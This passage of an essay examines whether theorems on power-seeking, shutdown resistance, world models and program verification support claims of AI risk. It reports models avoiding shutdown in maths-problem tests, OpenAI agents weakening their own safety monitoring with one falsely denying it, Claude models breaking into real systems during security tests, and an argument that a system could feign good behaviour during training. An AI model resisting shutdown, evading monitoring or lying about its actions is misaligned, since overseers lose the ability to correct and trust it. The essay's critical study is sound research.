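The claim that many capable agents will resist shutdown does not depend on such a theorem, since an agent with a task to finish usually has a reason to keep running. The test results are mixed. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to comply, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then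 eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence about how models would respond to shutdown requests whose purpose is clear, especially when a catastrophe is at stake.

An agent that accepted shutdown would refute the claim that all agents resist it, but would barely change a forecast about systems that companies train in the usual way. Before DReST training, Qwen and Llama were more likely than not to give something up to delay shutdown on over half of the test questions.

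## Whether the case for AI power-seeking depended on its theorems

An AI with a task to finish has a reason to stay switched on, and money, computers and information would usually help it too. Omohundro made this point in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it more generally in 2012. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some means are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure a disease will both do better if they survive, keep their present goals and acquire resources.

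Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom wrote much about power. Later writers used the word for what survival, resources and information have in common, which is that they let an agent achieve more. The original argument didn't use a theorem about power, because nobody had proved one. Omohundro did connect the argument with his derivation of expected utility, but an agent doesn't need complete preferences to find money useful. The collector with no preference between the egg and the album could use money to insure both.

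Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Usefulness:** power would help agents with many different goals.
- **Pursuit:** many intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- **Catastrophic pursuit:** many will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The claim that power is useful for many goals is close to common sense, but a forecast of catastrophe requires the further claim that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The informal argument moves quickly from the first claim to the second.

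### Counting reward functions

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; the published version is from 2021). Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek power, while others thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. Turner and his colleagues wanted to replace the dispute with mathematics.

The theorems use a standard model called a Markov decision process. In this model, the world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees its current state and picks an action, which takes it to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

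Suppose a robot will end up in one of four states and stay there for good: switched off, in the kitchen, in the hall or in the garage. The states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per hour, in some order, and the robot's only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of them, so the robot does better by avoiding shutdown in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases.

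The same is true of any four different numbers. If shutdown is best under some assignment, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen best, and swapping it with the hall's or the garage's makes that room best. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore produces three that don't, and no two produce the same one.

This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorems. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and list every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour one option over another if, whichever function they start from, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the other. (A tie would satisfy this definition, but they also give conditions under which the two options can't always tie.)

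They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get reward from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward an optimal policy collects starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. If every reward is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay can have a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3.

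More power isn't always worth having. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a power of 3/4 and going northeast to only 2/3, but northeast is optimal twice as often because north is a detour for most goals.

The theorems have several hypotheses:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- Its total reward is a sum of rewards for the states it visits.
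- The part of the world that offers more options contains a copy of the part that offers fewer.
- For the main result about shutdown, the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and shutdown is a state it can never leave.

Turner and colleagues pointed out some of the gaps themselves. In most real tasks, the agent cannot observe the full state, and learned policies are rarely optimal. They wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

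### What counts as a separate state

Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's single off state with nine harmless ones, in which it sits still and displays a digit from 1 to 9. With the three rooms, there are now twelve end states. Each is best in one-twelfth of the shuffled assignments, so a harmless state is best in 9 cases out of 12, up from 3 out of 12 when there was a single off state. The rooms and what the robot could do in them have not changed.

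Thorstad makes this objection with an imaginary region called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If the count of reward functions predicts behaviour, developers can make an agent safe by giving it a big enough Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that these states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

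A defender could answer that people train AI systems to care about what happens in kitchens and factories, not about which digit is on a screen. Such an agent would find many more differences that matter to it among the states it can reach while running. This is a good answer, but it relies on what agents will care about rather than on the number of states, so it restates the informal argument.

How the states are described also matters. A critic pointed out to Turner that one can add a log of the agent's actions to every state. If the log also records commands that the robot ignores after being switched off, shutdown no longer reduces the number of states the robot can reach, because as many different logs are possible after shutdown as before it. Turner agreed that instrumental convergence disappears under such a description unless one restricts the reward functions. Shah's robot that only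 twitches is a similar case, because if all goals about complete histories count equally, there is no reason to expect any particular behaviour.

### Actions that the agent can undo

The same critic objected that the theorem about keeping options open doesn't cover states from which the agent can take a reversible action. The theorem compares two actions that lead to regions the agent couldn't otherwise reach. If a robot can walk into the kitchen and back out again, walking in doesn't commit it to anything, so the theorem doesn't apply to that choice.

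Another result in the same paper limits the difference in power in such cases. If two states can each be reached from the other in one step, their power differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, that is at most 0.01. So if an AI could rent a computer or hand it back at any time, having the computer now would give it hardly any more power in this sense than not having it.

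The result about long-run rewards does allow reversible actions, but it concerns where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. It also isn't specific to shutdown, since by the same count the robot tends not to stay forever in the garage or any other single place. The robot can pass through the garage and leave, but it can't leave the off state, so to avoid staying there it has to avoid entering. A real company can switch a model back on, and if the model expects that, the theorem's assumption that shutdown is permanent doesn't hold.

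### Agents that are not optimal

Richard Ngo told Turner early on that theories of optimal policies would mislead people. He said that the optimal policy for a human would probably include being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, and that we can't learn anything about how people behave from it. Turner replied that physicists also start with simple models, and that one could add realism later. Turner has since written that Ngo was right and that ignoring the warning made his own work much less useful.

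*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal and illustrates its replacement with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. A program that values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0 will choose death. If death's value is swapped with that of either fruit, the program will choose that fruit instead. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two lead to death and four to fruit.

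A decision procedure is retargetable if changes like these always redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose every setting that leads to the first set has n such changes, and all the resulting settings are different. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. The procedure doesn't have to maximize anything. A program with a dial numbered from 1 to 6 is retargetable if it chooses death only at 1, but not if it chooses death at every number.

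What a program does under most settings depends on whether those settings assign values to its actions or to where it ends up. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose climbing down is the only way to survive. A program that values the actions themselves will choose a different one under four out of five settings, and die. If it instead values where it ends up, it will climb down and survive under most settings.

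Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to retarget. DQN, an older algorithm, never leaves the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so rewarding it for things outside that room has no effect. An algorithm that can explore further might stay in the first room for a key when keys are worth more than swords, and leave to fetch a sword when swords are worth more. They conclude that agents of the time were harmless because they lacked the skill to resist their designers, and that this could change as training improved.

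This result meets the objection about optimal policies and also covers agents that can't observe their whole environment. But it still counts every setting equally. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and the result can't be used to predict which settings they will choose. Turner and Tadepalli accept that the result isn't a concern for an AI whose goals match human interests, or for one whose decisions aren't retargetable.

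### Goals that fit the training

Training restricts which goals an agent is likely to have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to include this in the model in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random.

Several different goals can fit the same training equally well. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

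Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or avoid it. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the agent's learned goal gives a reward of 5 for shutting down, which it can collect only once, and 0.2 for every step spent at a charging station. Staying at the station for good is worth

0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.2 × 10 = 2,

so the agent shuts down. Now swap the two rewards. The station is worth 50 and shutdown 0.2, so the agent avoids shutdown. Neither state came up in training, so both goals fit the training equally well. If the agent can reach n places that it could visit often enough in this way, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such places, that is 90%.

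The proof requires that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Training therefore doesn't constrain the rewards of any state the agent can still reach. An AI that learned to run a warehouse and then runs a similar one doesn't meet this condition. Krakovna and Kramar list the condition among their simplifying assumptions, along with a finite world, rewards that are never negative, a high discount factor, an agent that learns a goal, and a random choice among the goals that fit its training.

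The random choice is the most doubtful of these. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope give a counterexample. Suppose a neural network learns to add four-digit numbers, and its training leaves out 100 of the possible problems. Each has 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the missing problems, and only one of them is right. If training chose among these at random, the network would almost certainly get them wrong, but real networks learn to add. The example shows that the number of goals that fit the training is a poor guide to which goal an agent will learn. It doesn't show that trained agents will accept shutdown, and training can still go wrong, as it did in CoinRun.

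### Turner's change of mind

Belrose and Pope criticized a different argument, that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Turner (2024) quoted their reasoning in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and applied it to his own work. (X-risk is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.) He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers of them. He said he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because he had thought that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. He argued that in modern training, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and that it doesn't follow that the finished system cares about reward.

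Turner was not announcing that AI is safe. He wrote that he was giving no positive argument that alignment is easy, and he listed dangers he still took seriously:

- people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects;
- competitive pressure to automate economic decisions;
- misuse by governments;
- the concentration of power in opaque systems and in the people who own them.

Turner mainly disputed the idea that ordinary language models would start to scheme after only light training on human feedback. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. When a commenter asked about very long training on difficult tasks, Turner agreed that it "could be a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would obviously end in disaster. That exception matters more now that companies train models to work alone on long tasks.

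He is still proud of the first paper and thinks the theorems are interesting as results about goals that an agent represents internally and plans with. By September 2024 he was much less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment, and most of the risk he still saw came from people misusing AI. This change isn't an overcorrection, because his reasons for it go well beyond the failure of a hypothesis.

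### Whether the informal argument can stand alone

According to Thorstad, theorists looked for theorems because their informal arguments had failed to persuade people. If that is right, a reader who doubted the informal argument until a theorem changed her mind should now return to her doubts. A reader who had already accepted the informal argument in 2012 loses only whatever confidence the theorem added.

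Thorstad doesn't think the second reader was right either, and gives separate reasons. He examines an argument that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that these agents would pursue some of their values far enough to disempower humanity. Misalignment comes in degrees, and an agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the agents hardly mind disempowering people, or want something else so badly that they would disempower them anyway.

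The usual evidence is that training sometimes rewards the wrong thing. One simulated agent, tasked with reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

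That exchange is good evidence that the model understood the instruction better than the tomato agent would have, but weaker evidence about what a system would do with real tools and a task to finish. An earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. Thorstad is right that someone who predicts a catastrophe has to argue that the motivation will be missing, but a conversation can't establish that a system will have it.

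*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one way training could make the problem worse. Suppose a system has acquired an ambitious goal that its developers don't share, and it expects them to penalize bad behaviour. It behaves well to protect its plans, so it earns high reward, and training strengthens the goal that led it to behave well. Once it notices that training is over, it seeks power more openly. This argument doesn't involve counting goals or require any of the theorems' hypotheses to hold. But it assumes that the system already has such a goal, so it gives a reason to expect that these goals would survive training, and other evidence is needed to show that they would arise.

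### From survival to catastrophe

Even if the theorems applied to real systems, they would not establish that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Resistance to shutdown doesn't by itself make an AI dangerous, though it makes a dangerous one harder to stop. Thorstad notes that an agent can be powerful in the theorems' sense and use its power to benefit humanity or save the whales.

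He also questions what the shuffled reward functions have to do with any actual agent. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of shuffling the values would favour a crime. But he was never likely to end up with those values, and adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Likewise, a count of shuffled goals is informative about an AI only if its training could easily have produced them.

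An older theorem deals more directly with resources. In a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent moves resources between them. As Thorstad explains, the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if it can use the resources better elsewhere. This would be alarming for humanity if the agent were indifferent to the region where people live, but a critic of the informal argument would dispute that assumption.

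The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked which goals are convergent if one assumes very little about what an agent wants. As Thorstad reports the results of Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, the only convergent goals are keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Power over people isn't among them. Gallow adds that disempowering humanity might close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. His results suggest that anyone who predicts that an AI will seek power has to assume something about what it wants. He doesn't claim to have shown that AI won't seek power.

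Tarsney is more sympathetic and finds some truth in the thesis. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and assumes that its goals come from a random process that treats all outcomes alike. If one position lets the agent do everything it could do from another, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends its abilities in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

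These results assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. The coherence argument was supposed to justify that assumption, but Tarsney says he is sceptical of the argument. He defends the assumption only as a standard one about rational choice.

Real choices usually open some options and close others. When they do, there may be no fact about which position gives more power. Suppose a guest will get one of four dishes. Under the first arrangement, she rules out one dish and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. Under the second, she picks a favourite and gets it with probability 1/2, and gets each of the other three with probability 1/6. The table shows her chance of getting a dish she likes under each arrangement.

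| Guest | Rules out one dish | Picks a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every dish except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one dish | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased guest wants the power to prevent things, while the fussy one wants the power to bring something about. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power is enough to predict the choice in every such case without knowing more about the agent's goals. The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. With most goals, an agent would be tempted to seek such power, unless trying meant giving up a great deal or the agent already expected to get what it wanted. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where a bid for power is risky.

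Tarsney's results support the claim that power is useful, and the claim that agents will pursue it if we know nothing about their goals. He gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each of them has complete power over the toppings. People lose power when an agent wants something they don't and neither side will give way.

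Another recent criticism concerns goal preservation, the prediction that an AI will stop people from changing its goals. A paper on what its authors call a timing problem denies that instrumental rationality alone gives an agent a reason to keep its goals. One reader replied that developers are likely to build AI systems that care about their own goals, because people care about theirs, current systems seem to do so somewhat, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. One author found this plausible and said that the paper had a narrow target, which left open whether an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons. The author added that an argument like the reader's covers fewer systems than Omohundro and Bostrom intended, since it assumes that a superintelligence will resemble minds we already know.

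### What AI systems have done

In the 2025 shutdown tests and the follow-up at Google DeepMind, clear instructions to comply removed all or nearly all of the resistance in several leading models. This result fits better with models that were trying to finish a task and had conflicting instructions about what to do first than with models that valued survival as a means to most of their ends. If the models had valued survival in that way, the instructions should have made less difference. In the informal argument, an unfinished task is also the simplest reason to resist shutdown, so the tests support a weak form of pursuit, in which some agents sometimes resist to finish their current task.

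In 2026, developers disclosed incidents that happened outside such artificial puzzles. In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence taken too far, but that it had no satisfying explanation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found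 no attempt at concealment.

In these incidents, agents gained access or removed an obstacle without authorization. That is some evidence for pursuit, and it doesn't depend on counting reward functions. It also weakens Thorstad's reply about GPT-4o, since a model that could probably explain why hacking strangers is wrong may still do it if it thinks the strangers aren't real. But the Claude models were carrying out an assigned task, and neither company reported that an agent stockpiled resources or tried to gain control over people. The evidence for catastrophic pursuit is therefore still indirect, and consists mainly of the expectation that more capable agents with larger tasks would go further in the same direction.

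The incidents also don't show why the agents acted as they did. Training that rewards finished work could produce an agent that seeks access because it sees how access would help, or one that has simply learned to push past obstacles. To tell these apart, researchers could offer agents extra permissions during a long task and vary whether the permissions are useful. An agent that takes them only when they help is treating access as a means, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, whereas one that takes them regardless has probably acquired a habit. Researchers could then increase the simulated harm to other people and see at what point the agent stops.

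## World models and program checking: two theorems cited for more than they prove

An agent that gathers money or access as a means to something else has to predict what it could do with them. Many researchers therefore think capable agents need a world model, roughly knowledge that lets an agent predict the results of its actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous, because people also use it for video generators and learned simulators. For more than fifty years, people have cited a theorem to show that world models are necessary.

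### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that successful regulators must model what they regulate. They hoped to give brain research a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates its owner's survival. Others had often suggested that brains build models, but only as a possibility.

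In their setup, the state of the system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, as low as possible. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has about 0.47, and a single certain outcome has 0. This criterion ignores whether the outcome is good, so a heating system that let the pipes freeze every day would meet it perfectly.

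Suppose that on cold days a controller sometimes turns the heating on, making the room warm, and sometimes leaves it off, so the room stays cold. It could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever one is more common overall. An optimal controller therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If two actions lead to that outcome, for example because there are two identical heaters, the controller can stop using one of them without changing the outcome. It then follows a rule that assigns one action to each state. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal controller follows such a rule, and Conant and Ashby count any controller that does so as a model of the system.

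This is a very weak sense of "model". A bolt that keeps a door shut counts as a model of the wind, because it does the same thing however the wind blows. The proof also lets the regulator see the state of the system directly, so it never has to infer it. Conant and Ashby conceded that a needlessly complicated regulator could be just as good without being a model. They also remarked that one could seemingly prove "practically any assertion one likes (such as that in our title)" by adjusting the definitions, though they believed their own definition was worth stating.

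Later writers often left these limits out. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, a dictionary entry, says that a good regulator "must be (contain) a model", although a bolt can be a good regulator without containing one. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* suspected that people had read the confident title, seen the citation count and assumed that somebody else had checked the proof. Imran Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024), concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, let alone a proof. In his view, a real model has to give the agent usable predictions about the system.

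### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth called the paper's title and summary the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he looked for conditions under which a regulator really would have to store a model, and found four:

- It makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
- It receives information in two batches and has to remember the first until the second arrives.
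- It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The second batch tells it which of many problems it has to solve, and the problems are varied enough that any difference in what it believes about the system would change the best answer to at least one of them.

Suppose a scout watches a valley and leaves a note for a commander, who will learn later what he has to decide. If the only possible decision is whether to cross the bridge, the note can say "cross" or "don't". If he might have to decide almost anything, the note has to give the probability of every possible situation in the valley. Wentworth proved that under his four conditions the stored information amounts to exactly this set of probabilities, which is a model in a much more ordinary sense.

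No real system is known to meet the first and third conditions exactly. The first also assumes expected utility maximization, which the coherence argument was supposed to establish, so applying this theorem to advanced AI raises the same dispute about completeness. One reader took the post to show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments. This may well be true, but the theorem doesn't show it, because training doesn't produce perfect decisions or perfectly economical memories.

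### Agents that succeed at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about agents in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. People can give the agent goals that consist of several steps in order, or of a choice between such sequences. For every goal up to some number of steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to satisfy any axioms of rational choice.

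Under these conditions, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can estimate the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Suppose a robot knows that a sticky door opens on 70% of attempts. An experimenter gives it a choice of two goals. It can press a left button and then have the door open at most six times in the next ten attempts, or press a right button and have it open more than six times. The chance of more than six is about 65%, so a competent robot presses the right button. If the experimenter changes six to seven, the chance of more than seven is only about 38%, and the robot presses the left button. From the switch at seven out of ten, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time.

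The estimate gets more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less. Halving the maximum error requires goals about four times as long. If an event has a true probability of 50%, the estimate from an agent that does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps is off by at most 10 percentage points. With goals of up to 201 steps, it is off by at most 5 points. If the agent has only a quarter of the best possible success rate, it takes goals of up to 201 steps to keep the error within 10 points.

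Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the very next step need not have learned any of these probabilities. They add that their theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

They then trained agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents. The researchers could still recover the world's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the theorem. The conclusion nearly held even though a hypothesis failed, but a world with 20 states is much simpler than the real one.

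Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the hypotheses, so the new theorem covers agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state, provided that they achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. It holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent has to know the probabilities to choose between the goals. An agent whose goals were stated in terms of what it can see could do perfectly well without knowing the hidden world. Both theorems therefore depend heavily on which goals the agent is given. Asking a robot to bet on how often a door will open is close to asking it for the probability, but a robot that only has to sweep the floor may never face such a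 question.

### Who would have been wrong in 1970

If "model" means something that makes predictions, a reader in 1970 would have been right to reject the claim in the title. The bolt is a good regulator but makes no predictions. Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated creatures and robots, have also made many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensor input. This result covers every good regulator, but its sense of "model" is weak, since the observer supplies the interpretation and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer could interpret the bolt as believing that the weather could be anything and never updating that belief.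 Wentworth, Richens and Cifuentes instead kept a stronger sense of "model" and restricted which agents their results cover.

It would have been a mistake in 1970 to go further and deny that an agent able to do many long and varied tasks must know a lot about how its world works. The reason to expect such knowledge was already available. An agent that doesn't know what it will have to do next can't throw away information that any of its possible tasks might require. This argument doesn't depend on entropy or on Conant and Ashby's definition of a model, so the weakness of their theorem didn't affect it. Suspending judgment would have been cautious but not unreasonable, because nobody had yet worked out how varied the tasks must be.

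### No checker for every program

The second case concerns a theorem whose proof nobody disputes. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, then stops if the procedure predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if the procedure predicts that it will stop. The procedure would be wrong about that program. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

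*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, applied this to AI safety. If we add a command that harms people to the end of any program, the combined program does harm only if the original part finishes, so a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem. The paper concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, although the text reports only that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. Papers still use the theorems this way. For example, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) cites Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable.

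*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives a short counterexample: a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer about every program, but a developer needs the answer about only one. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

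The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Such a checker could approve the printing program, reject one that begins by launching a missile, and return "don't know" for a third that it can't analyze. A company that ran only approved programs would never need a definite answer about the third.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and argued that restricted programs could never help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that it would hardly need to, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing what to calculate.

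The conclusion doesn't follow even if the assumption is true. A program could simulate any other program it received and throw away the result, and anyone could see that it would never hurt people. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same fact in their proof, where they treat running the original part as harmless because it is cut off from the world. They also accept that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and that computability theory can't settle whether we could have similar practical confidence in a superintelligence.

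### Building only programs that people can check

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem but draws a different lesson from it. The paper argues that developers should start with a few components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, rather than build an arbitrary system and then try to verify it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, each with a proof of its safety.

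An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation on each input, so it always stops. If its inputs have a limited length, a developer could in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues also suggest adding a filter, which they call a judge, to check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default.

When developers turn a language model into an agent, they run the network in a loop, which can remove the guarantee that the program stops. Limiting the number of steps restores that guarantee. Developers already limit the length of a language model's answers, which weakens the claim that useful AI has to be unrestricted.

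Melo and colleagues stress that a system that always stops can be checked but isn't necessarily safe. Someone still has to define what the judge should approve, which they consider the main practical difficulty. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up, for example by approving each of fifty small bank transfers that together empty an account.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that verification remains a problem even if AI is restricted to finite machines. No procedure can certify a safety property across all possible finite machines, and checking one fixed machine, though possible in principle, may take far too long in the worst case. The first point again moves from one program to all programs, but a developer doesn't have to certify every possible machine.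 The second is more serious, but a worst case shows only that some systems are hard to check, and developers can try to avoid building those.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that nobody can certify that a system will stay safe while it keeps changing itself, but the theorem rules out only a procedure that correctly decides, for every possible starting program, whether it will stay safe. Some individual programs can still be certified. Suppose each version of a program prints a number and then rewrites itself to print the next one, and the safety rule is never to print 500. A version that starts at 1,000 will go on changing for ever and will obviously never break the rule.

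### How hard learned systems are to check

A better argument for pessimism about verification doesn't need Rice's theorem. Training sets billions of numbers inside a large network, and nobody can read them as they would read a program a person wrote. There are also too many possible inputs to test. An input of 300 bits, less than forty letters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. And nobody can yet write down exactly what counts as harm. CSER agrees that complex programs may have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

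The number of inputs doesn't determine whether a network can be checked, because one proof can cover many cases. For example, we can prove that doubling any whole number gives an even number without trying each one. Melo and colleagues mention a method that checks whole regions of inputs together, since many networks behave like a linear formula within each region. The argument therefore needs evidence about how well such methods scale to larger networks.

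Researchers could collect some of this evidence by planting known faults in networks of different sizes and asking other teams to find them. The argument would be in doubt if the teams found nearly all the faults and the work grew only slowly with network size. It would be much stronger if they missed more and more faults as the networks grew. Researchers would also need to know how often systems that pass their tests misbehave in use. OpenAI couldn't find a satisfying explanation for why two of its agents weakened its monitoring. This is a small piece of evidence for the pessimists, but two agents can't show how the difficulty changes with size.

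### How the two cases compare

The claim that broadly competent agents encode knowledge of their world now has better support than Conant and Ashby gave it, because mathematicians have found related theorems. The broader claim that every good regulator contains a predictive model is false. Rice's theorem is true, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it. It remains plausible that large learned systems are hard to check in practice, but people have to support this with measurements. In terms of the earlier probability formula, someone who stops relying on both theorems should still be fairly confident of the restricted claim about world models, while their confidence in the claim about verification should depend on the results of those measurements.

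These two cases are not a random sample of arguments whose cited theorem does not apply. Both theorems are famous, and people wanted to repair or replace the arguments built on them. A claim with nothing left worth keeping would probably have led to fewer papers and be harder to find. Even two random cases would be weak evidence of how often informal claims survive. If only half of such claims left something worth keeping, two random cases would both do so a quarter of the time.
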